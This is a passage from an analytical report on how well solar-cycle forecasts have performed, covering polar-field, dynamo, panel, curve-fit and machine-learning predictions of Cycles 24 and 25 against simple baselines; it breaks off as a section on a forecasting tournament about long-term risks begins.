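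Cameron and Schüssler tested this explanation on artificial cycles whose sizes they drew at random, so that no cycle influenced the next. They used the activity three years before each minimum to predict the following peak. In a series of 23 random cycles, the correlation was 0.84, close to the 0.89 that the same rule gives for real cycles. In 1,000 series of eight cycles each, half of the correlations were above 0.83 and one in 20 was above 0.95. A high correlation over eight cycles is therefore weak evidence that a model has the physics right.

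When they replaced the standard latitudes with the recorded position of every sunspot group, the correlation in their own model fell from 0.90 to 0.33. They did not run Dikpati's model, but conjectured that it was open to the same problem. Dikpati replied with a run that used sunspot areas averaged over one solar rotation instead of 13. The correlation fell to 0.85 against equally detailed data but stayed high against the smoother data. Dikpati left the use of recorded latitudes for future work, so this run did not answer the main objection.

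A forecast made before the minimum cannot use this information. Cameron and Schüssler's own model gave a Cycle 24 peak of about 160 on the old sunspot scale for a minimum at the start of 2007, 130 for one in the middle of that year, and 110 for one at the start of 2008. The minimum came at the end of 2008, and the peak was about 81 on that scale.

### How much the Cycle 24 success proved

Dikpati had argued that the skill of any model "can only be judged a posteriori by the results". By that standard, Choudhuri and colleagues clearly won. But when two forecasts are opposite, one is likely to look good, and researchers published more than 100 forecasts of Cycle 24. The forecasts Karak collected range from below 50 to 260. If 100 forecasts were spread evenly over that range, about five would fall within five units of the outcome by luck.

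Polar-field forecasts did better as a group than forecasts made by other methods, so luck is a less likely explanation. But their successes were not independent, because they relied on much the same measurements of one unusually weak polar field. There was also still some doubt about why the method worked. Choudhuri and colleagues, including Jiang, at first said that the circulation carried the polar field down to where sunspots originate. Later the same year, Jiang and two of the same colleagues called this explanation erroneous. They now thought that the polar field and the next cycle were both effects of an earlier field at middle latitudes, part of which moved to the poles while part spread downwards. The forecast was the same under either explanation.

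The polar-field method has no record at short lead times that could settle such doubts sooner. It gives one peak per cycle, and the model used by Choudhuri and colleagues has a nearly fixed cycle length, so it does not give a useful date for the maximum or a monthly curve that forecasters could check along the way. The case for trusting it therefore rests on the physical mechanism and a handful of outcomes about 11 years apart, rather than on transfer from short lead times to long ones.

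### The same method on Cycle 25

Guo, Jiang and Wang (2021), in *A Dynamo-Based Prediction of Solar Cycle 25*, aimed to find out whether the earlier group had been "simply the lucky people". They reused the 2007 dynamo model with the polar field from the three years before the 2019 minimum. The model predicted a peak of 126, about 10 percent higher than Cycle 24's. The observed peak was 161, which was 38 percent higher than Cycle 24's.

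The forecast got the direction right but was less accurate than the average of all earlier maxima. Over both cycles together, the method has a skill score of 0.73 against that average, because its errors were 1 and 35, compared with 65 and 18 for the average. For Cycle 25 alone, the score is −2.8. The overall score is good only because Cycle 24 was far from average and the method predicted it almost exactly.

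Other forecasts based on the polar field were also too low. According to Karak, they averaged 121.9 for Cycle 25, with a standard deviation of 27.7. The average of all published forecasts was higher, at about 132. The official panel's forecast of 115 was also based largely on modelled polar fields.

Upton and Hathaway used the simple rule described above. Over Cycles 22 to 24, the sunspot maximum had averaged 95.6 times the polar field in gauss (1 gauss is 100 microtesla), plus or minus 8.3. The field measured in 2019 was 1.26 gauss, so they forecast a maximum of 120, plus or minus 10. A forecast from the Sun's axial dipole, a second measure of its magnetic field, was 114, plus or minus 15. The true peak exceeded the first forecast by about four times its margin of error and the second by about three times. In 2023, before the maximum, they had concluded that the solar cycle could now be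 predicted more reliably, because the precursors agreed with the modest cycle that seemed to be developing.

Solar Cycle Science's *Discover the Predictions!*, a forecasters' website, still calls the polar field one of the most reliable precursors and says it has been the most reliable predictor of each of the last three cycles. The same page, however, lists a forecast of 120 and an observed value of 160.8. The forecast uses the average ratio from three past cycles, so a close fit to those cycles is partly built in.

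### Explanations for the miss

One explanation in Karak's review is that forecasters measured the polar field before it had finished growing. That may explain forecasts made in 2016 or 2018, but it cannot explain those by Guo and colleagues or by Upton and Hathaway, who used the field at the minimum and still predicted between 114 and 126.

Early forecasts of the polar field were fairly good. In 2018, Upton and Hathaway used a model of the surface field to predict the difference between the north and south polar fields in 2020, and their average prediction was about 8 percent too high. Most of the error in forecasting Cycle 25 therefore came from the next step, from the polar field to the sunspots, which theory treats as nearly deterministic.

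Measurement error is a second possible explanation. Observers on Earth see the Sun's poles almost edge-on, and measurements differ between instruments. At the 2019 minimum, the axial dipole measured by the Wilcox Solar Observatory in California was about 20 percent higher than that derived from a NASA spacecraft. An error of that size is too small to explain the miss, because raising the polar field by 20 percent would lift Upton and Hathaway's forecast only from 120 to 144. An instrument that always reads low by the same proportion would cause no forecast error, because the ratio from past cycles would already allow for it. To explain the miss, the measurement would have to have been about a quarter too low in 2019 and accurate at earlier minima.

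The third explanation is that the models leave out some of the physics. Karak's main candidate is variation in the circulation that carries magnetic field towards the poles and through the interior, which most models hold constant. In 2019, Hazra and Choudhuri adjusted for this by including how quickly the previous cycle had declined, and forecast 139, plus or minus 16. That was closer to 161 than most polar-field forecasts, but one better result is no stronger evidence than the success with Cycle 24.

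The small sample may explain much of the surprise. Upton and Hathaway's margin of 10 reflects the variation among three cycles, which give only a rough idea of how much the ratio can vary. If the ratios are normally distributed and the margin is their standard deviation, a 95 percent range for a new cycle would run from about 70 to 170, which includes the observed peak of 161. Under these assumptions, the forecast was less precise than its margin suggested, and the miss does not by itself require new physics.

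The short record of polar field measurements doesn't fully explain the error, because a related precursor with a longer record also failed. This precursor is the lowest level of magnetic disturbance on Earth near a solar minimum, which reflects the Sun's polar field. Upton and Hathaway could compare it with the following maximum for 13 cycles. It gave a maximum of 132 ± 8 for Cycle 25, which was closer than the prediction from the polar field but still 29 too low.

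### A test with continually updated data

Weather forecasters keep adjusting their models to new observations rather than relying on one measurement. Jouve, Hung and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a dynamo model in *Forecasting the solar cycle using variational data assimilation*. They divided ten years of observations into one-year windows. In each window, they adjusted the model's circulation and starting magnetic field to fit the observed sunspot number and surface field. After the last window, they ran the model forward without further adjustment, and repeated the run with small random changes to get a range of forecasts.

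They tested the method on Cycles 22 to 25, cutting off the observations at different years. The table gives the average forecast of each peak, with a column for each cutoff year, counted from the year of the minimum.

| Cycle | 1 year before | Year of minimum | 1 year after | 2 years after | 3 years after | 4 years after | Observed peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 117 | 160 | 147 | 197 | 252 | – | 225 |
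| 23 | – | 149 | 209 | 201 | 205 | 190 | 180 |
| 24 | 143 | 114 | 88 | 87 | 109 | – | 116 |
| 25 | 124 | 146 | 114 | 73 | 96 | 166 | 161 |

The observed value for Cycle 22 comes from the study's own reconstructed data and is higher than SIDC's 213.

Jouve and colleagues say the forecasts converge on the true value as each cycle rises. That is broadly true of Cycle 23, but the forecast for Cycle 25 got much worse for two years after the minimum. With observations up to 2021, the average was 73, and the middle half of the runs lay between 67 and 78. The range was narrowest when the forecast was furthest from the eventual value of 161.

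The forecasts made in the year of the minimum have a skill score of about 0.2 over the four cycles, relative to a baseline that predicts the average of all earlier maxima. The forecasts made two years later score about −0.5, mainly because of Cycle 25. Earlier experiments by members of the same team had suggested that the method could predict solar activity 10 to 15 years ahead, but those experiments used artificial observations generated by the dynamo model itself, so they could not reveal errors caused by differences between the model and the real Sun.

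The tests on past cycles also involved hindsight. The team chose the values of two settings that best reproduced the known peaks of Cycles 23 and 24. For Cycle 22, where the first results were poor, it added runs that gave less weight to the sunspot number. A real forecast for Cycle 25, published in 2020 and made with an earlier version of the method, predicted a peak of 92, plus or minus 10. When the team reran the forecast from about the same date with its revised method, it got 146. This reduced the error from 69 to 15, but most of Cycle 25's rise was already on record when the team did the rerun. The maximum of Cycle 26, probably in the mid-2030s, will be the first that can test a forecast made with the revised method before a cycle's minimum.

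## Solar Cycle 25: forecasts made before it began and after

For each solar cycle, NOAA and NASA appoint an international panel that turns dozens of competing forecasts into a single official one, which operators can use for planning. The panel for Cycle 25 issued its final forecast in December 2019, the month the cycle began, and it was far too low. In October 2023, a year before the maximum, NOAA published a replacement that was much more accurate. Both forecasts used the same standard curve, so comparing them gives an idea of how much nearly four years of observations improved the forecast.

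### How the panel reached its forecast

According to its slides, the Solar Cycle 25 Prediction Panel asked for forecasts in December 2018, accepted them until 1 February 2019 and searched the literature for others. Its 12 members considered about 61, ranging from roughly 30 to 250 on the current sunspot scale. About 12 came from precursors, nine from models of the surface field or the dynamo, and six from machine learning. Most of the others extended statistical patterns in past cycles. About half used the old sunspot scale.

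In April 2019 the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center reported the panel's preliminary forecast, a peak of 95 to 130 between 2023 and 2026. The center's *Solar Cycle 25 Forecast Update* (2019) gave the final forecast as a peak of 115 in July 2025, plus or minus eight months. The panel set a margin of 10 either way on the peak, so its final range of 105 to 125 was little more than half as wide as the preliminary one.

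The panel reached its consensus by judgement. According to Miesch, it assessed the submitted forecasts and chose the height and starting date of a standard cycle curve to match. The modelled polar fields carried the most weight, but the slides also mention the long minimum, which often comes before a weak cycle, and conclude that "all indications point to a weak cycle". These indications were not independent, because a weak polar field also tends to prolong the minimum.

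Cycle 25 peaked at 161 in October 2024, 46 above the panel's central forecast and 36 above the top of its range. The peak came nine months before the panel's central date and one month before its earliest date. A forecast that repeated Cycle 24's peak would have been about as accurate as the panel's, and one that used the average of all earlier maxima, 179, would have been off by 18.

The panel's margin of 10 was also far too narrow, given the past errors of similar methods. Douglas Biesecker of NOAA, who chaired the Cycle 24 panel and co-chaired the one for Cycle 25, lists errors for several methods over Cycles 19 to 23 in *Update, or Lack Thereof, to the Solar Cycle 24 Prediction*. The best three used magnetic disturbance on Earth as a precursor, with root-mean-square errors of 24 to 30 on the old scale, or about 34 to 42 on the current one. By that standard, the miss of 46 was only slightly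 worse than usual.

### Why the panel did not update it

Miesch reports that the panel "made no provision for updating the forecast" but does not say why. Biesecker had defended the same practice during Cycle 24. He recalls in *Solar Cycle Update* that the Cycle 24 panel could not agree on a forecast in 2007 and settled in 2009 on a peak of 90, on the old scale. Other forecasts made while the cycle was rising ranged from 59 to 90. Biesecker thought it should not matter whether the peak was 80 or 90, and wrote, "We won't chase a number, unless it's clear we are 'wildly' wrong." Users were to treat the official forecast as guidance on whether the cycle would be below average, average or above average. The peak was about 81, so leaving the forecast unchanged did little harm.

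The panel's forecast for Cycle 25 got even the cycle's rough size wrong. Biesecker had suggested that future panels might forecast only a size class: small for peaks up to 90 on the old scale, medium up to 140, and large above that. The panel's forecast of 115 converts to about 80 on the old scale, a small cycle, but the actual peak converts to about 113, a medium one.

Forecasters could already correct the forecast by fitting a standard curve to the sunspot numbers so far. Biesecker's slides show that this method gives an accurate peak from about 30 months into a cycle, which Cycle 25 reached in mid-2022. NOAA published its replacement forecast more than a year later, at first only on a test website. According to the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Solar Cycle Progression*, the panel's forecast remained on the main site until February 2025, four months after the maximum.

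### More than 130 other forecasts

Most other forecasters also expected a weak cycle. Karak lists more than 130 forecasts of Cycle 25 published up to 2024, whose predicted peaks have an average of 132 and a standard deviation of 39. The table below groups them by year of publication and compares them with the observed peak of 161. It leaves out forecasts that gave no figure and those published before 2016, most of which need converting from the old scale. It keeps the few repeated entries in Karak's list.

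| Year published | Number of forecasts | Average forecast | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 32 | 117 | 58 |
| 2020 | 11 | 129 | 36 |
| 2021 | 18 | 113 | 54 |
| 2022 | 18 | 149 | 33 |
| 2023 | 19 | 151 | 30 |
| 2024 | 16 | 139 | 36 |

Forecasts published from 2016 to 2021 average 118, nearly the same as Cycle 24's peak of 116. Karak finds that forecasts became more accurate only after 2022, once the cycle was clearly growing. The table broadly supports this, although the improvement begins with forecasts published during 2022 and does not continue. Forecasts from 2024 were slightly worse than those from 2023, though some may have used older data because of publication delays.

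Even among forecasts published from 2022 to 2024, only about a quarter came closer to the actual maximum than the average of earlier maxima did. Foxon (2025), in *Solar Cycles*, reached a similar conclusion from a separate survey of more than 100 forecasts, which averaged 127 and ranged from 50 to 233. Foxon suggests that most of these were too low because Cycle 24 had been weak, and that many forecasts of Cycle 24 were too high because the three cycles before it had been strong.

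Karak's average forecast for Cycle 24 seems to contradict this account. It is 105.88, below the observed peak of 113 that Karak gives, yet Karak concludes that forecasters expected a strong cycle. The average is probably still on the old sunspot scale. Multiplying it by 1.43 to convert it to the new scale gives 151, well above SIDC's official peak of 116. Karak's average for Cycle 25 appears to include this conversion, because the listed forecasts average 132 with it and 128 without it. If this explanation is right, the average forecast was about 35 too high for Cycle 24 and 29 too low for Cycle 25.

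### How NOAA's replacement works

The replacement fits the panel's standard curve to the sunspot numbers observed so far. The curve gives the sunspot number *f* at time *t*, in months:

*f*(*t*) = *A*(*t* − *t*₀)³ / (exp[(*t* − *t*₀)²/*b*²] − *c*)

*A* mainly sets the height of the cycle, *t*₀ its starting date, *b* the time it takes to rise and *c* the shape of its decline. The first few years of a cycle contain too little information to estimate all four. Miesch therefore fixes *c* at 0.42 and calculates *b* from *A*:

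*b* = 15.6 + 8.18/*A*^(1/4)

A larger *A* gives a smaller *b*, because strong cycles rise faster. Only *A* and *t*₀ remain to be fitted to the data.

Because taller cycles reach their maximum sooner, the panel's errors in size and date were related. On this curve, a cycle that peaks at 115 takes about 69 months from *t*₀ to reach its maximum, while one that peaks at 161 takes about 60. With the right height, the panel would have put the maximum eight or nine months earlier, close to the actual date.

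A burst of activity can push a simple fit too high. Three years into Cycle 24, after a sharp rise in 2011, such a fit would have been up to about 100 above the later observations. Miesch reduced this problem by averaging each month's fit with the fit from nine months earlier. In tests on past cycles, averaging slightly increased the typical error three years into a cycle but slightly reduced it by 3.6 years. Cycle 25 was already more than 3.6 years old when NOAA released the forecast. Miesch also tried intervals of six and 12 months on the same past cycles and found that none was clearly best, so the choice of nine probably matters little.

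To estimate the uncertainty, Miesch applied the method at the same month of Cycles 6 to 24 and recorded the errors. The published range covers the smaller half of the overestimates and the smaller half of the underestimates, so the actual value should fall inside it about half the time. NOAA's website explains this for the shaded bands on its charts. But the National Weather Service's *New experimental forecast will provide more accurate predictions, updated monthly* (2023) announced a peak between 137 and 173 without giving a probability, so readers could easily have assumed that the peak was almost certain to fall in that range.

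### What the tests on past cycles cover

Miesch tested the method at three, five, seven and nine years into past cycles. Only the three-year tests consistently show whether it can predict a coming peak, because the maximum has usually arrived by the fifth year. The three-year tests also have the largest errors. From about five years into a cycle, the forecasts change little. The largest remaining errors near the maximum come from cycles with two peaks, which the curve cannot reproduce.

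The tests compare the method with other versions of the same curve fit, but not with a baseline such as the mean cycle. They therefore show which version works best but do not provide a skill score.

The October 2023 forecast for Cycle 25 had a central value of about 153, with a range of 137 to 173, and put the maximum between January and October 2024. The actual peak of 161 fell within that range and came in October 2024, the last month of the predicted dates. But when Miesch applied the method to earlier data from the same cycle, the May 2022 forecast was 184, which was 23 too high and less accurate than the average of earlier maxima. Relative to that average, the skill score rises from −0.6 for the May 2022 forecast to 0.8 for the October 2023 forecast. These scores cover only one cycle, but they illustrate how much the method's accuracy can change with lead time.

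### Rival forecasts made while the cycle was rising

Upton and Hathaway fitted the same type of curve in 2023, but with different values for *b* and *c*. They combined the result with magnetic precursors and forecast a peak of 134, plus or minus 8, in late autumn 2024. The date was nearly right, but the forecast peak was 27 too low, more than three times their margin.

Upton and Hathaway's curve fit had put the peak at about 135 since May 2022, and they thought it unlikely to change by more than 10 percent. In tests on the last 14 cycles, the fit had typically come within 10 percent of its final value after about three years. The observed peak was 19 percent higher than the fit. In May 2022, NOAA's method gave 184, using a version of the same formula and the same sunspot record. The gap of 49 suggests that neither version's own margin captured the uncertainty about the shape of the cycle.

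McIntosh, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *Overlapping Magnetic Activity Cycles and the Sunspot Number*, expected one of the strongest cycles on record. They describe solar activity as a series of overlapping 22-year magnetic cycles. Each ends with an event they call a terminator, when the old cycle's magnetic bands cancel at the equator and the new cycle's sunspots start to multiply quickly. They found that a longer interval between terminators tends to precede a weaker sunspot cycle:

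next maximum = 516 − 30.5 × years between terminators

The correlation was −0.795. They expected the next terminator in the first half of 2020, which gave a predicted peak of 233 with a 68 percent range of 204 to 254. They called this forecast preliminary and warned that the predicted peak would be lower if the terminator came later.

The terminator came in December 2021, so the interval was 10.85 years. McIntosh, Leamon and Egeland (2022), in *Deciphering Solar Magnetic Activity*, therefore lowered the forecast to 184 ± 17 (68 percent confidence). They were right to reject the consensus that the cycle would be weak, but their revised forecast was 23 too high. Because the interval was close to the median of 10.64 years, the formula predicted a nearly average cycle. The average of earlier maxima was slightly more accurate than the revised forecast.

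The two margins are also hard to reconcile. The 95 percent margin was 63, nearly four times the 68 percent margin, but in a normal distribution it would be only about twice as large. A 95 percent margin of 63 would then imply a 68 percent margin of about 32, which would have been wide enough to include the observed peak.

*On the Strength and Duration of Solar Cycle 25* (Riley, 2022) used a statistical method that had beaten the average cycle in 75 percent of hindcasts for the previous 24 cycles. The method predicted a smoothed peak of about 110 in December 2024. The actual peak was 51 higher, so the average cycle would have been a much better forecast. A method can beat the average cycle in most hindcasts and still make large errors in the others, and the 75 percent figure does not measure the size of those errors.

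The table compares these forecasts with the panel's and with one from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which Miesch quotes. The ranges represent different levels of confidence, and the panel did not give a confidence level for its range.

| Forecast | Date | Months before the maximum | Forecast peak | Stated range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 panel | December 2019 | 58 | 115 | 105–125 | −46 |
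| McIntosh and colleagues, first forecast | June 2020 | 52 | 233 | 204–254 | +72 |
| McIntosh and colleagues, revised | September 2022 | 25 | 184 | 167–201 | +23 |
| Riley | October 2022 | 24 | 110 | – | −51 |
| Upton and Hathaway | May 2023 | 17 | 134 | 126–142 | −27 |
| NASA Marshall | October 2023 | 12 | 137 | 116–210 | −24 |
| NOAA's replacement | October 2023 | 12 | 153 | 137–173 | −8 |
| Average of earlier maxima | Any | – | 179 | – | +18 |

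NOAA's replacement is the only forecast in the table that beats the average of earlier maxima.

### How much was left to forecast in October 2023

By October 2023, Cycle 25 was almost four years old and much of its rise had already happened. The smoothed sunspot number for June 2023 was 125, above the panel's central forecast for the peak. NOAA's method had to estimate how much further the cycle would rise, and it could use data from 19 past cycles on how a rise that steep usually continues. Before a cycle begins, there is no rise to fit, so forecasters have to rely on precursors or on the average of past cycles.

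NOAA's success is therefore evidence about forecasts made in roughly the fourth year of a cycle. It is weak evidence that such forecasts are calibrated, because it is a single case of a peak falling within a 50 percent range. NASA's much wider range also contained the peak, as did SIDC's October 2023 forecast of 140 to 185.

The apparent accuracy also depends on the sunspot count used to score the forecast. NOAA's forecast was for the international sunspot number, which peaked at 161. NOAA's own count had a smoothed peak of 153.6, according to Jspace News' *Sunspot counts show the Sun's cycle past its 2024 peak* (2026), and the central forecast would look almost perfect against that count.

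The method may be more useful after a maximum, when the height of the cycle is known. The tests at seven and nine years directly measure how well the curve predicts the decline. An operator planning a mission for the late 2020s can use such a forecast several years ahead, at least until the next cycle begins.

The method offers much less notice of the next maximum. NOAA expects Cycle 26 to begin between January 2029 and December 2032 and has not yet issued a forecast for it. Miesch does not expect the curve fit to be reliable in the first two years of a cycle, and the fit for Cycle 25 took about three years to settle. If Cycle 26 reaches its maximum in the usual four to five years, operators would have one to three years' notice of the peak.

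## Machine-learning forecasts of the sunspot number

NOAA's curve fit assumes the typical shape of a cycle and estimates only two numbers, while a neural network has to learn that shape from the sunspot record. Researchers often train a network to predict only the next month and then use it to forecast a whole cycle, so the forecast can reach 100 times as far ahead as the predictions they tested.

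### From one month to a whole cycle

*Solar Cycle Prediction Using TCN Deep Learning Model with One-Step Pattern* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a temporal convolutional network, which calculates each output from a window of earlier values. During training, the network receives 20 consecutive smoothed sunspot numbers and estimates the 21st. The training program adjusts the network to reduce the error in these estimates across the training data.

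To forecast further ahead, the program feeds the network its own output, a method called recursive forecasting. The network first predicts month 21 from months 1 to 20. The program then drops month 1 from the window, adds the prediction for month 21, and runs the network again to predict month 22. After 20 rounds, the window contains only predictions. A ten-year forecast takes 120 rounds, so the last 100 have no observations as input.

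Zhao and colleagues used 3,293 monthly values, ending in September 2023. They trained the network on the first 2,470, which run to about 1955, and kept the other 823 for testing. For comparison, they trained another network to make direct forecasts, which output all of the next 120 months at once from the previous 1,200. The table gives the average errors in sunspot units. The last column is calculated from their results for individual cycles.

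| Method | Lead time | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error, Cycles 20–25 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next month from real data | 1 month | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.44 |
| Recursive | Up to a whole cycle | 43.72 | 52.92 | 40.30 |
| Direct | Up to 120 months | 18.52 | 23.35 | 18.10 |

Zhao and colleagues describe these as results for Cycles 20 to 25, but their averages also include Cycles 15 to 19, of which 15 to 18 fall in the training period. Leaving out the earlier cycles changes the errors only slightly, as the last column shows.

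The network's mean absolute error is 25 times larger when it runs on its own output. In that mode its root-mean-square error is 53, well above the 38 that Clette and colleagues found for the mean cycle. The two figures cover different sets of cycles, so the comparison is rough, but the recursive forecasts were probably worse than the mean cycle.

### Why the one-month test is easy

A typical error of about 2 looks impressive for a quantity that can exceed 200, but smoothing makes the next month easy to predict. In SIDC's formula, neighbouring values share 12 of their 13 months, and the change between them is:

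*S*ₘ₊₁ − *S*ₘ = (*R*ₘ₊₇ + *R*ₘ₊₆ − *R*ₘ₋₅ − *R*ₘ₋₆) / 24

If two recent months were each 60 higher than the corresponding months a year earlier, the smoothed number would rise by only 5.

Zhao and colleagues do not compare their network with a no-change baseline, which repeats the last value, but the baseline's error can be estimated. In an average cycle, the smoothed sunspot number rises from about 9 to 179 and falls back in roughly 131 months, so it changes by at least 2.6 a month on average. The baseline's mean absolute error at one month would therefore be at least 2.6. The network's error of 1.74 is about a third lower, so it probably had some skill at one month.

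A slightly better rule is to assume that the smoothed number will repeat last month's change. The error of this rule depends on only four monthly counts, each divided by 24. *Solar Activity Spikes* (Carrasco, Aparicio and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74 percent of monthly counts since 1749 lie within 20 of the smoothed value. If the counts scatter independently around a smooth curve with a standard deviation of 20, the rule has a root-mean-square error of about 1.7, compared with the network's 2.34. This rough estimate suggests that a rule needing no training could match the network.

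Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, report that many machine-learning papers present plots of forecasts against actual values as proof that a method works, without comparing it with a simple benchmark. They explain that such plots mislead because even a no-change forecast looks accurate on them. Its curve is the true curve shifted one step to the right, and readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves instead of the vertical gap, which is the error.

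Hewamalage and colleagues also warn that forecasts one step ahead and 400 steps ahead can depend on entirely different features of the data. A forecast of next month's sunspot number depends largely on recent values, while a forecast five years ahead depends on the strength and timing of the cycle.

### Two models that look the same at one month

A one-month test shows little about a model's accuracy at longer lead times. Suppose, for example, that solar activity is 50 above its average. One model predicts that this departure will shrink by 2 percent a month, and another predicts 1 percent. For *h* months ahead, they forecast departures of 50 × 0.98ʰ and 50 × 0.99ʰ.

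| Months ahead | Shrinking by 2% a month | Shrinking by 1% a month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 44.3 | 47.1 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 14.9 | 27.4 | 12.5 |

A short test cannot show which of these models is better when monthly counts often differ from the smoothed curve by 20 or more. With that much noise, a difference of 0.5 would take about 6,400 independent months, or more than 500 years, to reach twice its standard error. Smoothing removes much of the noise, but the test scores remain very close. If the better model had a root-mean-square error of 2.34 at one month, like the network's, the other's would be about 2.39. Training a network on next-month errors therefore does little to make its decay rate accurate.

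Sixty months ahead, the difference is much larger, but so are the errors from other causes. If those errors are typically about 38, as in the test of the McNish-Lincoln method, telling the two models apart would take about 37 independent cases, and the sunspot record contains only 24 complete numbered cycles.

Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, gives a general formula for this kind of error. If the true monthly factor is *φ* and the model's is *φ* + *δ*, then a departure *y* leads to an error after *h* steps of:

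error = *φ*ʰ*y* − (*φ* + *δ*)ʰ*y*

Moreira describes the result as exponential divergence, but in this example both forecasts eventually return to the average, so the difference between them peaks at 12.6 after about 69 months and then shrinks. The difference between forecasts of a quantity that kept growing would have no such limit.

Moreira's main point is that shorter time steps provide more data points and often a better fit, but require more rounds of feedback for a forecast of the same length. With yearly steps, the two models above would already differ by 5 after one step, but there would be only a twelfth as many values to train on. Monthly data make the sunspot record look larger, but it still covers the same number of solar cycles.

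### Direct forecasts

The usual way to avoid feedback is to train a network to forecast directly at the desired lead time. *Daily Predictions of F10.7 and F30 Solar Indices with Deep Learning* (2026) compares direct and recursive forecasts of solar radio emission and finds that direct forecasts are more accurate at longer lead times. In the sunspot study, direct forecasting cut the mean absolute error from 44 to 19. Zhao and colleagues call the direct forecasts "a little better", but they used the recursive network to forecast Cycle 25.

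The direct network's root-mean-square error of 23 is well below the mean cycle's 38. That would be remarkable, because Clette and colleagues found that the latest observation hardly improves a forecast more than two or three years ahead. But each training example for the direct network covers 1,320 months, or 110 years. The training data provide 1,151 such examples, and any two of them overlap. Zhao and colleagues also chose the input length by trial and describe no separate data for that choice, so the test cycles may have influenced it.

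Recursion can be the better method. Green, Day and Abdallah (2025) show in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that repeatedly applying a nonlinear model can represent patterns that a direct model misses, although it can also amplify errors in the model's estimated parameters. Which method does better depends on the model and the noise. In Moreira's own test, on 13 years of Portuguese public contracts, a neural network had its lowest error with daily steps, although feedback should have increased its error most at that step size. A forecaster therefore has to test each method at the intended lead time.

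### The record on Cycle 25

Zhao and colleagues' recursive network forecast a maximum of 135.3 in October 2024. The month was right, but the observed maximum was 161, about 26 higher. The forecast could be made only about half a year before the maximum, because its last input was the smoothed value for September 2023, which SIDC could not calculate until it had the count for March 2024.

Curve fitting, a much simpler method, gave almost the same answer. SIDC quotes a fit from the Solar Cycle Science website with a maximum of 135.4 in September or October 2024. NOAA's fit, made in October 2023 with several months less data, had a maximum of 153. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless judged their forecast better than most, partly because it was above 125, which the sunspot number had already passed.

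Other machine-learning forecasts varied widely. In Karak's *Solar cycle prediction*, 36 of the 136 forecasts of Cycle 25 use machine learning. Their predicted maxima have a mean of 133 and a standard deviation of 36. The lowest is 57, below every maximum on record, and the highest is 229. Both forecasts were published in 2019, before the cycle began.

Karak finds that machine-learning forecasts improved only once the cycle was a few years old, and the listed forecasts support this. Of those published from 2016 onwards, 34 plainly describe a machine-learning method. The 15 published by 2021 predict a maximum of about 120 on average, with a root-mean-square error of 61. The 19 published from 2022 to 2024 average about 141, with an error of 36. Even the later group was much less accurate than a forecast equal to the average of all earlier maxima, which would have been 18 too high.

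Some of the stated margins of error were far too narrow. A 2023 forecast by Su and colleagues gave 133.9 ± 7.2, which missed the actual maximum by almost four times the margin. A 2022 forecast by Prasad and colleagues was closer, at 171.9 ± 3.4, but its error was still about three times its margin.

Machine-learning forecasts were slightly more accurate than forecasts overall. The means and standard deviations in Karak's review imply a root-mean-square error of about 46 for the machine-learning forecasts and 49 for all forecasts. Timing may explain some of this advantage. Of the forecasts published since 2016, more than half of the machine-learning ones appeared in 2022 or later, when the cycle was well under way, compared with 46 percent of all forecasts.

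The shortage of past cycles affects every method, but especially networks with thousands of adjustable parameters. Upendran and Díaz Baso (2026), in *Machine Learning Applications in the Solar Interior and Atmosphere*, note that with only about two dozen cycles for training, a network can easily fit chance patterns in the record. They add that most networks extend surface measurements such as the sunspot number without estimating the magnetic field inside the Sun. They expect more from methods that combine machine learning with dynamo physics.

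### A test with baselines

Kadakol, Deshmukh and Bendre (2026) published much more informative tests in *SHAPE*. They forecast solar flares, sudden bursts of radiation that satellites have counted consistently since 1995. Their method splits the monthly flare count into a fixed curve for the typical cycle and a departure from that curve, and a small network predicts only the departure. The network's predictions are still fed back as inputs month by month, but the curve stays fixed, so the forecast cannot drift away from the cycle altogether.

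Kadakol and colleagues compared this method with two baselines, the curve without the network and the count at the same stage of the previous cycle. They trained the method on data up to 2020 and tested it on 2021 to 2025. They also ran rolling-origin tests from the solar minima of 2008 and 2019, rebuilding the method each time from earlier data. The table gives the mean absolute error in flares per year. The busiest years have about 3,600 to 3,900 flares.

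| Years forecast | Curve and network | Curve alone | Previous cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 | 235 | 259 | 197 |
| 2009–2014, from the 2008 minimum | 453 | 503 | 501 |
| 2020–2025, from the 2019 minimum | 238 | 265 | 191 |

The network improved on the curve alone by about 10 percent in every test. Compared with a forecast that repeated the previous cycle, its error was 10 percent smaller for the forecast starting in 2008 but 25 percent larger for the one starting in 2019. Kadakol and colleagues call simple baselines "strong competitors", and they found the same at a lead time of one day. Their second network, which forecast whether the next day would bring a strong flare, scored 0.351 on a standard measure of hits minus false alarms, compared with 0.353 for repeating the previous day's result.

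The previous-cycle baseline does well here partly because the yearly flare totals of the last three cycles peaked within about 10 percent of one another, although their sunspot maxima ranged from 116 to 180. Kadakol and colleagues suggest that satellites may miss overlapping flares when the Sun is very active. The same baseline would have underestimated Cycle 25's maximum sunspot number by 45.

The method also takes the height of each new cycle from the one before, so it does not test whether a network can predict a cycle's strength. Its uncertainty range was meant to contain 99.7 percent of outcomes but leaves out possible errors in that height, and the sunspot count for 2024 was above the range.

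Even the rolling-origin tests involve a little hindsight, because a minimum can't be dated until at least six months after it has passed. More importantly, there are only two of them, and the network won one and lost the other. The 2021–2025 test does not count as a third case, because it covers almost the same years as the test from 2019. NOAA plans to extend the flare catalogue back to 1975, which would allow further tests from the minima of 1986 and 1996.

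## Forecasters scored over three years and their beliefs about 2100

Researchers can rerun a sunspot method from any date in the record, but they cannot ask people today what they would have predicted in 1990. Forecasts of AI risk rest mostly on human judgement, so testing them means writing them down and waiting. The Forecasting Research Institute began such a test in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one aim was to find out whether accuracy over a few years is linked to people's forecasts of distant dangers such as human extinction.

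### How the tournament worked

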